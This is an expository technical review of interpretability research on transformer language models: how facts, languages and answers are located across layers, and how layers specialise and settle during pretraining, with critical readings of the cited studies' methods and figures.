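Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to locate the information that a model uses to recall a fact. GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, continues one of their prompts, "The Space Needle is in downtown", with "Seattle". In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the input embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which made the correct answer less likely. They then repeated this run with one layer embedding restored to its clean value.

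The effect of a layer embedding is the probability of the answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Over about 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the layer embedding at the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, almost half the loss. Restoring MLP outputs at this position, several neighbouring layers at a time, recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

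The peak at layer 15 marks a stretch of layers in which the last subject token's vector carries most of the information needed for the answer. It doesn't mean that layer 15 contains the fact. If researchers restore this vector at the input, it holds only a fragment of the name, and the other fragments are still noisy. If they restore it near the top of the network, the final position has already copied noisy information from it. In between, the vector has gathered the full name, and later layers haven't used it yet.

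Meng and colleagues found further evidence that MLPs contribute to the recall. Restoring a vector in the lower layers lost most of its effect when they prevented the MLPs at this position from responding to it. However, the size of the MLP peak depends on the type of corruption. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that different MLP layers can appear important when researchers replace the subject with another name instead of adding noise.

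### From the subject to the answer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how the fact gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. They blocked attention between chosen positions over a few layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J. Their account has three steps in the Space Needle example.

When a prompt mentions the Space Needle, the early MLPs add many of its attributes to the vector at the last token of its name, whether or not the prompt asks for them. Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to this vector and measured the proportion of the top-scoring words that were related to the subject. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, cancelling the early MLP outputs reduced this proportion by nearly 90%, while cancelling attention outputs instead reduced it by less than 30%.

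Information about the relation, here "is in downtown", then reaches the final position. The harm from blocking attention to these words peaked in earlier layers than the harm from blocking attention to the subject.

Finally, attention heads in the middle and upper layers use the relation to extract the matching attribute, "Seattle", from the subject's vector. Blocking attention from the final position to the subject in these layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. In GPT-2 XL, attention performed the extraction in about two thirds of the prompts. Some heads seemed to store links between subjects and attributes in their weights, so facts are not confined to the MLPs that Meng and colleagues had singled out.

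GPT-J shows a two-stage pattern similar to GPT-2 XL's, and Liu and colleagues found two corresponding groups of layers for the same prompt in Pythia-12B. The peak at layer 15, however, is specific to GPT-2 XL and to one way of corrupting its input.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues also changed facts by rewriting the weights of one middle MLP layer, for example to make GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in another city. They took the success of these edits as support for their localisation. If that inference were right, edits should work best at the layers where the effect measured by tracing is largest.

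In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found almost no relationship in GPT-J between the causal tracing effect at a layer and how well editing that layer worked. For ordinary edits, the choice of layer alone explained about 95% of the variation in success, and the tracing effect for the particular fact explained practically nothing more. Even for a type of edit designed to resemble causal tracing, the tracing effect explained only about 3 percentage points more of the variation.

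Because each layer adds to a running sum, an edit can make the model place the Space Needle in Paris even from a layer that contributes little to the original answer. The edit only has to write enough of "Paris" into the subject's vector before later heads read it. Hase and colleagues don't reject causal tracing, because it identifies the vectors that carry the information during a forward pass, whereas editing requires finding weights that can be changed to get a different output.

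Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tried to make a model more truthful by changing a few attention heads. When they made the best possible change to each head, editing randomly chosen heads worked about as well as editing the heads that a localisation method had picked. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the information was originally in the edited heads.

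Localisation can still help if the aim is an edit that lasts. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) used a more detailed analysis than causal tracing to find the components that look up a fact, then edited those components. They report that these edits held up better when they rephrased the question or tried to retrain the model on the old fact. So the usefulness of localisation for editing seems to depend on both the method and what counts as success.

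### Questions that need two facts

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model must recall John Lennon, the bridging entity, before Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied such prompts in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia models and found that the models identify the bridging entity in early layers, at the last token of its description ("Imagine"). The information then moves to the end of the prompt, and the models look up the second fact in later layers.

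This order can cause failures. If the model usually looks up Lennon's spouse in the early layers but identifies Lennon only after layer 15, the layers that could have supplied the answer have already run.

Biran and colleagues tested this explanation by back-patching. They recorded a layer embedding from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer, and ran the rest of the network again, so the vector with the bridging entity passed through the earlier layers a second time. For up to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

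That figure is the share of questions for which at least one patch produced the answer, not the success rate of any one patch. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer. If each pair had an independent 0.2% chance of producing the answer by luck, 63% of questions would have at least one success. Real patches are far from independent, so this calculation exaggerates the role of luck. Still, a fairer measure would fix the two layers in advance and test them on new questions. The result does show that some failures are not due to missing knowledge, because back-patching leaves the weights unchanged.

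The two steps occur in the same order in all three model families. This order also fits the experiment on Claude in which replacing "spider" with "ant" in the middle layers changed the number of legs in the answer. The depth of the first step depends on the question, since the model may need more layers to identify a rare bridging entity or may fail to identify it.

### The language of the middle layers

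A multilingual model could process each language separately or translate everything into a common form. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) examined Llama 2 models, which were trained mostly on English text. They gave the models tasks such as translating a French word into Chinese, and applied the logit lens to each layer at the position where the answer should appear.

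In the early layers, the lens gave little probability to either the Chinese word or its English equivalent. In the middle layers, the English word was more probable, and the Chinese word overtook it only in the last few layers. Given "fleur", the lens's output would change from nothing recognisable to "flower" and then to "花", although neither the question nor the answer contained English.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the model translates into English first, because a lens can only express a vector in words from the vocabulary. If the middle layers represent the idea of a flower in a form common to all languages, and this form lies closest to the English word, the lens will show "flower". Wendler and colleagues favour this interpretation.

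In a follow-up, *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), Dumas, Wendler and colleagues patched in the average of a concept's vectors from several languages. The models could still express the concept in the target language, and often did so better than with a vector from one language. This suggests that the vectors aren't tied to particular languages.

The language used in the middle layers depends on the training data. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained on much more Japanese used both Japanese and English in their middle layers. In 2025, Anthropic also found a shared middle stage in a newer model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, where some features were active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, and language-specific features were mainly near the input and output.

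### Counting letters

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) describe a case where a model seems to hold the answer but does not give it. They asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models to complete prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answers were split equally among 1, 2 and 3, and most models were right about a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing. Qwen 2.5 3B almost always answered 1, and Llama 3.2 3B gave the three answers about equally often.

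Linear probes did much better. In Qwen 2.5 3B, they predicted the number of letters in a single token with more than 90% accuracy in the first layers, and the number in a whole word with more than 80% accuracy from its last token. Accuracy was below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer. The probes could also predict the correct count when the model then gave a wrong one.

Datta and colleagues decided against control tasks because none of their test words had appeared in the probes' training data. This rules out memorising words, but a probe could still do the counting itself. Suppose a model splits "pineapple" into "pine" and "apple", and the last vector has separate entries for the number of p's in each part, 1 and 2. A linear probe can add them to get 3, even if the model never does. The results therefore show that the spelling is readable, but not that the model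 has computed the count.

To see where the correct answer loses out, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the gap

gap = P(model's answer) − P(correct answer)

In Qwen 2.5 3B, the gap grew by about 4 percentage points at the second-last layer's MLP, 9 at the last layer's attention step, and 8 at the last layer's MLP. In Llama 3.2 3B, nearly all of the effect, about 7.5 points, came from the last MLP. Larger models and versions trained to follow instructions showed similar patterns.

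Datta and colleagues interpret this as the last layers suppressing a correct answer. But they calculated the gap only for prompts that the model got wrong, so it had to be positive by the end. The gap can also grow while the correct answer becomes more likely. For example, if the wrong answer rises from 10% to 50% and the correct one from 5% to 25%, the gap grows from 5 to 25 points. This may have happened in Qwen, where the last layer raised the probability of "1" by about 30 points on average but widened the gap by only 17. If both figures cover the same prompts, the correct answer gained about 13 points.

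Patching gave weaker results. Datta and colleagues changed the word or the letter in the prompt, then restored vectors from the original run. Restoring the attention outputs at any one layer recovered less than 5% of the lost preference for the correct answer, and no head specialised in passing on the letters. However, restoring one late head in Qwen made the answer 10% to 15% worse, which supports some late interference. A more direct test would be to switch off the last layer's contribution and check whether the model then counts correctly.

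### Directions for correct answers

The idea that a model holds better answers than it gives also motivates Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*. They showed models a multiple-choice question together with one of its answers and recorded the vector at the last token, scaled to length 1. From 50 questions, they computed

direction = average of (vector with the correct answer − mean vector with the wrong answers)

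For a new question, they chose the answer whose vector had the largest dot product with this direction. With Gemma 2 2B, this was right on 66.5% of science exam questions, compared with 44.4% for choosing the answer the model gave the highest probability. Accuracy improved for all five models they tested, which came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. A trained linear probe did about as well as the simple average.

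They report that the direction worked best at 56% to 70% of the network's depth and suggest a common transition there. The evidence for this range is weaker than the evidence for the direction itself. The lowest depth setting they tested was 0.60, and Llama 3.2 1B did best on the validation questions at that setting (layer 9 of 16, or 56%), so its true optimum could be lower. The upper limit is also uncertain because they place the optimum of Qwen 2.5 7B at layer 22 of 32, but the published model has only 28 layers, and layer 22 of 28 would be at 79%.

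Their results for the three smallest models also differ in how sharply accuracy peaks:

| Depth setting | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 44.2% | 53.0% | 65.0% |
| 0.70 | 40.2% | 60.6% | 67.6% |
| 0.75 | 53.2% | 53.0% | 67.8% |

Gemma has hardly any peak in this range. Llama appears to do best at a depth of 0.75, but something must have gone wrong in that measurement. The correct answer supposedly had the highest score in 53.2% of questions and the lowest in 54.0%, which is impossible because the two add up to more than 100%. A safer conclusion is that correct answers are readable somewhat past the middle of the network in all three families, which agrees with the results on text embeddings.

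Armstrong and colleagues also argue that models have separate directions for different kinds of correctness, because directions from different tests were nearly at right angles. Yet in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the direction from the science questions raised accuracy on a biology test by 20 points, while the biology test's own direction didn't improve it. They attribute this to the biology test's small, noisy set of examples. Noise would also push two estimates of the same direction towards a right angle, so the angle alone can't show that the model has separate directions.

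The method depends heavily on the format of the prompt. The direction from the science exam did not help the models choose among five answers they had written to each trivia question. Using it gave 35.3% correct, compared with 36.0% for the model's first answer and 46.7% for choosing the best of the five every time. The written answers were often full sentences, so their last token came at a different point than in the short answers that had defined the direction.

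## How do the layers come to differ during pretraining?

Before training, the layers of a language model are practically interchangeable. Their weights are usually drawn at random from the same distribution, so layer 20 does the same kind of thing as layer 3, but on an input that includes the output of the 19 layers before it. Any specialisation, such as lower layers processing grammar and higher layers recalling facts, has to come from training. To study how it arises, researchers have compared random networks with trained ones and measured each layer at a series of checkpoints.

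### What depth does in random networks

Even random layers change the geometry of the vectors in systematic ways. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, describe each document at each layer by two numbers. Let μ_d be the mean layer embedding of the document's tokens, μ_ref the mean over the tokens of all other documents, and C the covariance matrix of the document's tokens around μ_d. With δ = μ_d − μ_ref, the numbers are

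u = ‖δ‖² / √(tr C²)

d_C = (tr C)² / tr C²

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The document dimension d_C is the participation ratio, a version of effective dimension, over the tokens of one document. The document distinguishability u is high if the document's tokens lie far from those of other documents relative to their own spread. For example, if the tokens have a variance of 1 in each of four directions and their mean is 2 away from that of the other documents, then d_C is 4 and u is 4/2 = 2. Doubling the length of every vector changes neither number.

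The texts were 96 long documents, split equally among books, scientific papers and government reports. Song and colleagues left out the first 16 positions, the last position, and any token whose vector was more than eight times as long as the median, so outlier tokens hardly affect the results.

To make the random networks, Song and colleagues took the architectures of eight trained models and replaced all the weights inside the layers with random numbers. They did this 156 times, using standard deviations from 0.005 to 1. The input embeddings kept their trained values. In 58 runs, the later layers mostly ended in what they call collapse, where u is high and d_C is low because a document's tokens have become nearly alike. In 90 runs, the later layers mostly ended in noise, where u is low, d_C is high, and documents are hard to tell apart. Only eight runs ended in the region between collapse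 and noise.

Small weights mostly led to collapse and large ones to noise. The collapse probably occurs because small random weights make attention nearly uniform, so each head adds almost the same average at every position. If attention adds the same vector to every token in a document, and that vector is perpendicular to δ and equally long, ‖δ‖² doubles while C stays the same, so u doubles. Large weights concentrate attention on a few arbitrary tokens. In the more conventional of the two random schemes, the change from collapse to noise came at standard deviations between 0.014 and 0.04. This range includes 0.02, the usual initial standard deviation for these architectures, and earlier theory suggests that networks are easiest to train near such a boundary.

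The change per layer shrank roughly in proportion to 1/l, where l is the layer number. This is expected if each layer adds an update of similar size to the running sum of earlier updates.

### Where trained models end up

The eight trained models had 28 to 48 layers and came from five families, though five were Qwen models. They entered the central region at a median relative depth of 0.11 and stayed there. Distinguishability rose quickly in the early layers and slowly afterwards, while d_C rose slightly and then declined. In the second half of the network, typical values were u = 1.08 and d_C = 117. Song and colleagues derive a formula that converts these values to an average cosine of about 0.09 between two tokens of the same document, after subtracting μ_ref.

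All the trained models lie in this region partly by definition, because Song and colleagues drew its boundary where points from trained models begin to outnumber points from random ones, with both groups weighted equally. The two groups overlap near this empirical boundary, and other documents or models could shift it. The close agreement between the trained models is better evidence. On a logarithmic scale, their typical distance from the group's centre corresponds to a factor of 1.2, compared with 1.9 to 24 for groups of random networks that shared a scheme and scale.

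Untrained networks are more alike than trained ones when measured by CKA, which compares how two networks arrange the same inputs. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 14 models on 800 problems and found an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. This is compatible with the results for u and d_C, which describe only how widely the vectors spread. Because untrained models can have a high CKA, a high value doesn't show that two models have learned the same thing.

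Some random networks also pass through the central region on their way to collapse or noise. To distinguish passing through from staying, Song and colleagues modelled the movement from layer to layer:

v(l+1) = α v(l) + F(x(l)) + noise

Here x is the position (log u, log d_C), v is the step a layer makes, α measures how far each step continues the previous one, and F is the average push at a given position. In random networks, α was 0.29, and F pushed paths near the centre apart along one direction. In trained models, α was about zero, and F pushed paths back toward the centre from every side.

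In trained models, differences between paths shrink by only an estimated 1.1% per layer, or 28% over 30 layers, and noise dominates the change at any single layer. The equation also assumes that all layers have the same effect on a document at the same position, so it cannot show that layer 5 does a different job from layer 25, although it can distinguish trained networks from random ones.

### The first 512 steps of Pythia

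Song and colleagues then measured 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. At step 256, almost none of the points from the second half of the network lay in the central region. By step 512, most of them did, and α had fallen from about 0.5 to about zero. Song and colleagues interpret this change, which they observed in a single training run, as a phase transition. It took less than 0.2% of the run, but no checkpoints exist between these two steps, so it could have been gradual within that interval.

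At step 0, before any training, 89% of the points were in the region, but the vectors were only moving through it in a nearly straight line, with an average cosine of 0.99 between successive layer-to-layer steps. During training, the later layers first left the region and then returned. Over the same period, d_C fell sharply and recovered, then declined again late in training.

We can infer little about a model's predictions from this kind of geometry. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) compared Pythia models that started from different random weights. Their predictions became more similar between steps 16 and 256, became less similar until about step 2,000, and then slowly converged again. The predictions were moving apart at about the time Pythia-1.4B entered the region that trained models share.

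### Early layers settle first

A layer has settled when further training no longer changes how it represents a given text. Diehl Martinez and colleagues measured this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They ran the same batch of text through every checkpoint they studied and computed

convergence of layer l at step s = CKA(output of layer l at step s, output of layer l at the last step)

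The output here is only what attention or the MLP adds to the residual stream. In every model, earlier layers converged toward their final state sooner than later ones. Larger models also converged sooner overall, because more of their later layers converged early. A fifth of the way through training, the average score in the 2.8-billion-parameter model was 0.8 for MLPs and 0.7 for attention, compared with about 0.5 in the two smallest models.

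*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) found the same order with a different measure. Its method builds a dictionary from a model's activations, adding an activation whenever the existing entries reconstruct it badly. Each entry is labelled with the text and token it came from, so the method can compare two checkpoints by the proportion of labels they share. In Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, only the first two layers converged to their final state, and only in the last third of training. Skean and colleagues, using measures of geometry, also saw the earliest layers stabilise first.

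The two methods give different estimates of how soon layers settle, partly because sharing the same dictionary entries is a stricter test than having a high CKA. Using the last checkpoint as the reference also affects when layers appear to settle. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) followed an OLMo model through a final stage in which the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, fell to zero. The model's representations kept changing while the rate was high and converged as it dropped. Pythia's learning rate also declines during training, so its layers would come to resemble their final state even if they had more to learn. The declining rate would affect all layers, so it does not by itself explain why the early ones settle first.

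A simpler explanation is that a layer's output depends on its input. Suppose the weights of layer 20 stopped changing at step 1,000 while those of layers 1 to 19 continued to change. The output of layer 20 would still change, so the layer would look unsettled under CKA. Layer 1's output depends only on its own weights and the input embeddings. Layers therefore may not finish learning in the order their outputs settle. Feeding each layer the same recorded inputs at every checkpoint would help separate changes in its weights from changes in its input.

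Diehl Martinez and colleagues looked for an explanation in the weights by measuring the effective rank of the matrices that write to the residual stream, as a fraction of the largest possible rank. Attention layers where this fraction was at least 95% at the end of training tended to converge early, with correlations between 0.73 and 1.00 depending on the model. For MLPs, the correlation fell from 0.63 in the smallest model to 0.11 in the largest. These figures depend on cut-offs the researchers chose, and the correlation of 1.00 in the smallest model comes from only six layers. The researchers call the relationship purely correlational.

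### Late layers compress most

Billa (2026) finds in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* that the largest early changes in effective dimension are at the other end of the network. He trained six small transformers, with 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks such as copying, sorting, addition and modular arithmetic. At each checkpoint he measured the effective dimension of the vectors for 200 examples of each task.

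The effective dimension dropped sharply within the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovered. Billa compared layers in four of the models, and the drop was strongest in the last layers in all 32 combinations of task and model. For modular arithmetic, for instance, the effective dimension at the lowest point in an eight-layer model was 14.8 after the first layer and 2.3 after the last. Once the model had learned the task, the middle layers had recovered, but the last layer was still compressed.

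Billa describes the collapse as spreading from the top of the network downwards, but the 32 comparisons measure how far each layer had been compressed at one moment, so they don't show which layer started first. He attributes the pattern to the last layers receiving the strongest training signal, because they are closest to the output, where the loss is calculated. To test whether these layers are important, he froze one layer of a two-layer model during the first 1,000 steps. In one run, the model learned addition 14,000 steps later when the last layer was frozen and 8,000 steps earlier when the first layer was frozen. With another random seed, freezing either layer delayed learning. Billa concludes that the experiment provides no reliable causal evidence.

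He also trained probes to predict the characters of the answer. In the two-layer model, probe accuracy on addition, multiplication and sorting improved 3 to 11 times as much in the deeper layer as in the shallower one. The probes appeared to find answers before the model could give them, but part of this gap arises because the probes were scored on individual characters and the model on whole answers. Just before a four-layer model learned to add two-digit numbers, it got 41% of answers right, while the probe predicted 76% of characters correctly. If errors were independent, 76% accuracy per character would make only 44% of three-digit answers entirely correct.

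The effective dimension always collapsed before the model learned each of the harder tasks. This is of limited use for predicting learning, because the effective dimension reaches its lowest point so early that anything the model learns later in training must follow it. Among tasks of similar difficulty, the effective dimension did not predict which one the model would learn first.

How early a layer settles and how much it compresses are different properties. Suppose that at step 500 a layer arranges texts along a single line by how common the next word is, and at the end of training along a single line by topic. If topic and word frequency are unrelated, the effective dimension is 1 at both checkpoints, but the CKA between them is zero. Conversely, if vectors with a variance of 100 along one direction gain a variance of 1 in each of 50 others, the effective dimension, measured as the exponential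 of the entropy, rises from 1 to 7, while the CKA between the old and new vectors is 0.998. The last layer can therefore compress strongly in the first thousand steps and still be the last to settle.

It is less clear whether the pattern in Billa's small models also holds for natural text. He found a similar drop and partial recovery in three Pythia models, where the effective dimension fell by 50% to 90% and reached its lowest point between steps 32 and 256. However, he compared these measurements across kinds of text, not across layers. The last layer may also be less likely to expand again in the small models, because they choose among only 41 characters, few of which are possible answers to some of the tasks, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

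### Three phases at the last layer

Measurements on language models support this doubt. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed OLMo-2 and Pythia models through pretraining. They recorded the vector after the last layer at the last token of up to 15,000 web texts and calculated its effective dimension across texts. Although the loss fell almost steadily, they found three phases:

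| Phase | Effective dimension | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | Falls rapidly | Produces repetitive text that ignores the context |
| Entropy-seeking | Grows two- to threefold | Increasingly matches the frequencies of short word sequences |
| Compression-seeking | Declines again | Improves at questions that depend on longer contexts |

The last layer thus expands again after its early collapse, unlike in Billa's small models. Li and colleagues report the same three phases in intermediate layers, so they track only the last layer. These phases describe a change across the whole network, in addition to any differences between layers. OLMo-2 7B may go through further rounds of expansion and compression later in training.

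To see whether a model relied on short sequences, Li and colleagues compared its probabilities with those obtained by looking up the longest matching passage in the training data. In nearly three quarters of cases, this passage had at most four tokens. The two sets of probabilities agreed most closely late in the second phase. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mostly in the third phase. The link between the phases and these changes is a correlation, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and many abilities improve during a phase that lasts for much of training.

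The directions with less variance still matter after compression. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten directions with the most variance in Pythia-1B, accuracy on four-option science questions fell from 83.8% to 22.5%, about what guessing would give. When they removed those ten directions and kept the rest, accuracy was 84.9%.

The same phases appear in a much simpler model with one linear map and an unembedding matrix. This model learns to separate frequent tokens first, which expands the space. It separates rare tokens later, and they have to share directions already in use because there are fewer dimensions than tokens. The strongest directions grow fastest, so the effective dimension falls. This compression disappears when all tokens are equally frequent or when there are enough dimensions for all of them. The simple model plausibly accounts for the last layer, whose vectors feed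 directly into the unembedding matrix, but it can't explain differences between layers because it has no stack of layers.

Li and colleagues also measured effective dimension during the later training of Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1. Effective dimension rose during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned from example answers, and during direct preference optimisation, in which it learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Effective dimension fell during reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check.

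Compression during reinforcement learning, the last stage, coincided with less varied answers. With 16 attempts at each competition maths problem, the model did better after reinforcement learning than before, but with 256 attempts the earlier version solved more. The stages also differed in data and objective, so these results do not show that the change in geometry caused the change in behaviour.

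### The unembedding matrix has to learn too

The last layer's vectors affect the output only through the unembedding matrix, which also starts out random. If h is the final vector and w is a token's row in this matrix, the token's score is h·w. Between two checkpoints, the score changes by

Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

A model can start to predict the right word because its layers have changed, because its unembedding matrix has changed, or both. Suppose the last layer outputs h = (1, 1), whose second entry is positive when the subject is plural. If the unembedding rows are (1, 0) for "are" and (1.2, 0) for "is", then "is" gets the higher score, 1.2 against 1. If the rows later become (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), "are" gets the higher score, 1.5 against 0.5, although no layer has changed.

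He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, trained a crosscoder on the unembedding matrices of 32 checkpoints to track how the rows for groups of tokens changed. In three Pythia models, the matrix changed most between steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. This was shortly after Pythia-1.4B entered the central region of the phase diagram. In OLMo-2-7B, the largest changes came at 1% to 3% of training, but they were not clearly distinguishable from chance.

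By step 512, a probe on the final vectors of Pythia-6.9B could tell almost perfectly whether a sentence like "The keys to the cabinet" needed a singular or plural verb. The model itself was still guessing. Replacing its unembedding matrix with the one from any other intermediate checkpoint did not help on this task. It did help with ordinary prediction in Pythia-1B, where the matrix from step 1,000 lowered the loss on vectors from step 256 by 1.50 nats. (A nat is a unit of loss, and 1.50 nats means that the correct token's probability is 4.5 times as high on average.)

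This affects any attempt to use the logit lens to determine when a layer learns something. At an early checkpoint, the lens may not detect information that a layer already contains, because the unembedding matrix can't yet express it. Using the final matrix instead does not fully solve the problem. For Pythia-1B at step 1,000, this substitution raised accuracy on the verb task from 80.0% to 92.5%, but accuracy was only 56.6% when He and colleagues first rotated the final matrix to match the orientation of the step-1,000 matrix as closely as possible.

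He and colleagues also trained four models with 31 million parameters, three of which differed only in the learning rate of the unembedding matrix. With a higher rate, the matrix developed earlier, and the gap between what a probe could read and what the model could output closed sooner. Final losses differed by no more than 0.06 nats. They trained only one model per setting. The effect could also be weaker in larger models, because the unembedding matrix makes up about 42% of the parameters in these models, compared with 10% in Pythia-1B.

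## Does information migrate between layers as training proceeds?

Researchers who look for migration usually summarise a property's position in the network with one number, the depth centre, and track it across training checkpoints. The centre shifts towards the input in some models and towards the output in others. But the studies calculate it from different quantities, and a shift doesn't necessarily mean that information has moved between layers.

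### What a falling depth centre can mean

If s₁ to s_L are a probe's scores after each of L layers, the depth centre is

depth centre = (1·s₁ + 2·s₂ + … + L·s_L) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_L)

Three very different changes in a four-layer model all lower it:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Depth centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 3.00 |
| Lower layers catch up | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.50 |
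| Top layer declines | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.57 |
| Both happen | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.00 |

Only the last row looks like a property moving to lower layers. In the other cases, either the lower layers catch up while the top layer stays as good as before, or the top layer declines and no lower layer improves.

The size of the fall also depends on how the layers are weighted. Subtracting a chance level of 0.2 from every score increases the fall between the first and second rows from 0.5 to 0.83 layers. Tenney and colleagues weighted each layer by the rise in score at that layer, which gives a fall of 1.5 layers, from 2.5 to 1, if the score at the input is zero.

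Even the last row wouldn't show that one layer had transferred what it had learned to another. If layer 5 comes to represent grammatical number, gradient descent has trained it to compute number from its own input (relearning), whether or not layer 9 already did so. The residual stream then copies number to later layers, so a probe's scores may rise at every layer from 5 upwards even though only layer 5 has learned anything new. The computation has moved only if layer 9 has also stopped doing it.

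### Lower layers catch up in a multilingual model

In *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models*, Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022) retrained XLM-R, a 12-layer model that fills in hidden words in 100 languages. They saved 39 checkpoints over 1.5 million steps and trained linear probes on them. The probes' tasks included labeling the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject and verb, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

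Blevins and colleagues found that the depth centre fell on both tasks in every language they examined layer by layer. For grammatical relations, it fell by 2.79 layers in Japanese, 1.79 in Czech, 1.61 in English and 1.08 in Hindi. For inference between sentences, it fell by 2.49 layers in Bulgarian, 2.25 in English, 0.77 in Chinese and 0.43 in Hindi. They conclude that the model first acquires knowledge in its higher layers, and that it then spreads to lower ones.

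Some of these figures are too large to come from raw accuracies. The inference task has three possible answers, so guessing gives about 33%, and the best accuracy in any language was 62.9%. If every layer scores between these two values, the centre of a 12-layer model can fall by at most about 1.9 layers, even if the layers' ranking reverses completely. The researchers describe their weights as relative performance and give no formula, but the weights must exaggerate the differences between layers, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

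The last layer also got worse for many languages, even though the model's predictions of hidden text kept improving in all of them. On average, the best internal layer beat the last by 7.59 percentage points on grammatical relations and by 2.93 on inference. The last layer plausibly does worse because it specialises in the training task, as with text embeddings.

This decline probably explains little of the fall in the centre. If eleven layers score 80% and the last scores 72.4%, a centre weighted by raw scores is only 0.04 layers lower than if all twelve score 80%. The lower layers kept improving late in training, so the centre seems to have fallen mostly because they caught up, with some loss at the top.

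A probe trained on one language and tested on another gave a similar result. The centre fell by an average of 1.10 layers for grammatical relations and 1.02 for inference, and by 1.66 layers for matching the words of an English sentence with those of its translation. But throughout training, the lowest layers, up to about layer 4, often transferred much worse between languages than the others. All these results come from a single training run.

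### Inference moves up in BERT

In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) followed nine tasks through five training runs of BERT, each starting from different random weights. They used published checkpoints up to step 2,000,000 and trained additional models to cover the first 20,000 steps in more detail. They calculated the depth centre from the mixture weights that a probe learns when it reads all layers, as in one of Tenney and colleagues' two versions.

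Between steps 100 and 1,000, the centres of all nine tasks moved into the lower half of the network. They then rose until about step 10,000, while accuracy increased steeply. The tasks separated over the next several hundred thousand steps, as grammar and simpler aspects of meaning settled near the middle, the topic of a text moved lower, and sentiment and inference between sentences moved higher. The order from grammar to meaning that Tenney and colleagues found in trained BERT models therefore appears quite late in training.

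The centre before training has little to do with language. Even when the model's weights were random, the probes scored above 60% (macro-F1) on parts of speech and on which words refer to the same thing, probably because they could recognise individual words. The early dip may occur partly because the probes stop using random mixtures and start using the first useful information about context, which appears in the lower layers.

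Inference moved up in BERT but down in XLM-R. Both results can be right because the two centres measure different things. Suppose the layers of a four-layer model score 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.82. The centre weighted by these scores is about 2.5, but a probe may learn to give most of its weight to layer 4, which would put its centre close to 4. The lower layers of a model can therefore improve while the probe gives increasing weight to an upper one.

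Unlike XLM-R, BERT is also trained to judge whether two sentences belong together, which may encourage its upper layers to represent relations between sentences. XLM-R had seen about 5 million training examples by its first saved checkpoint, while BERT had seen about 2.6 million sentence pairs by step 10,000, so any similar early climb in XLM-R would have been largely over before the first measurement.

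In BERT, the centres were similar across the five runs, which suggests that a probe's weighting of layers is not arbitrary even when several contain the same information. The directions that the probes used for the same task were more than 80 degrees apart between runs. Within a run, they turned by about 45 degrees from one checkpoint to the next during the steep phase of learning, and still by 5 to 20 degrees at the end. Representations can evidently keep rotating long after a task's depth has become fairly stable. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues describe their study as correlational because they did not intervene in training or in the forward pass.

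### Concept neurons spread out from the first layer

A decoder-only model shows another upward shift. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) looked for MLP neurons that respond to concepts such as "house" or "earthquake" in BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model with 24 layers. For each of 200 concepts and each language, they ranked all neurons by how well their activation distinguished sentences with the concept from sentences without it, then counted how many of the top 500 were in each layer.

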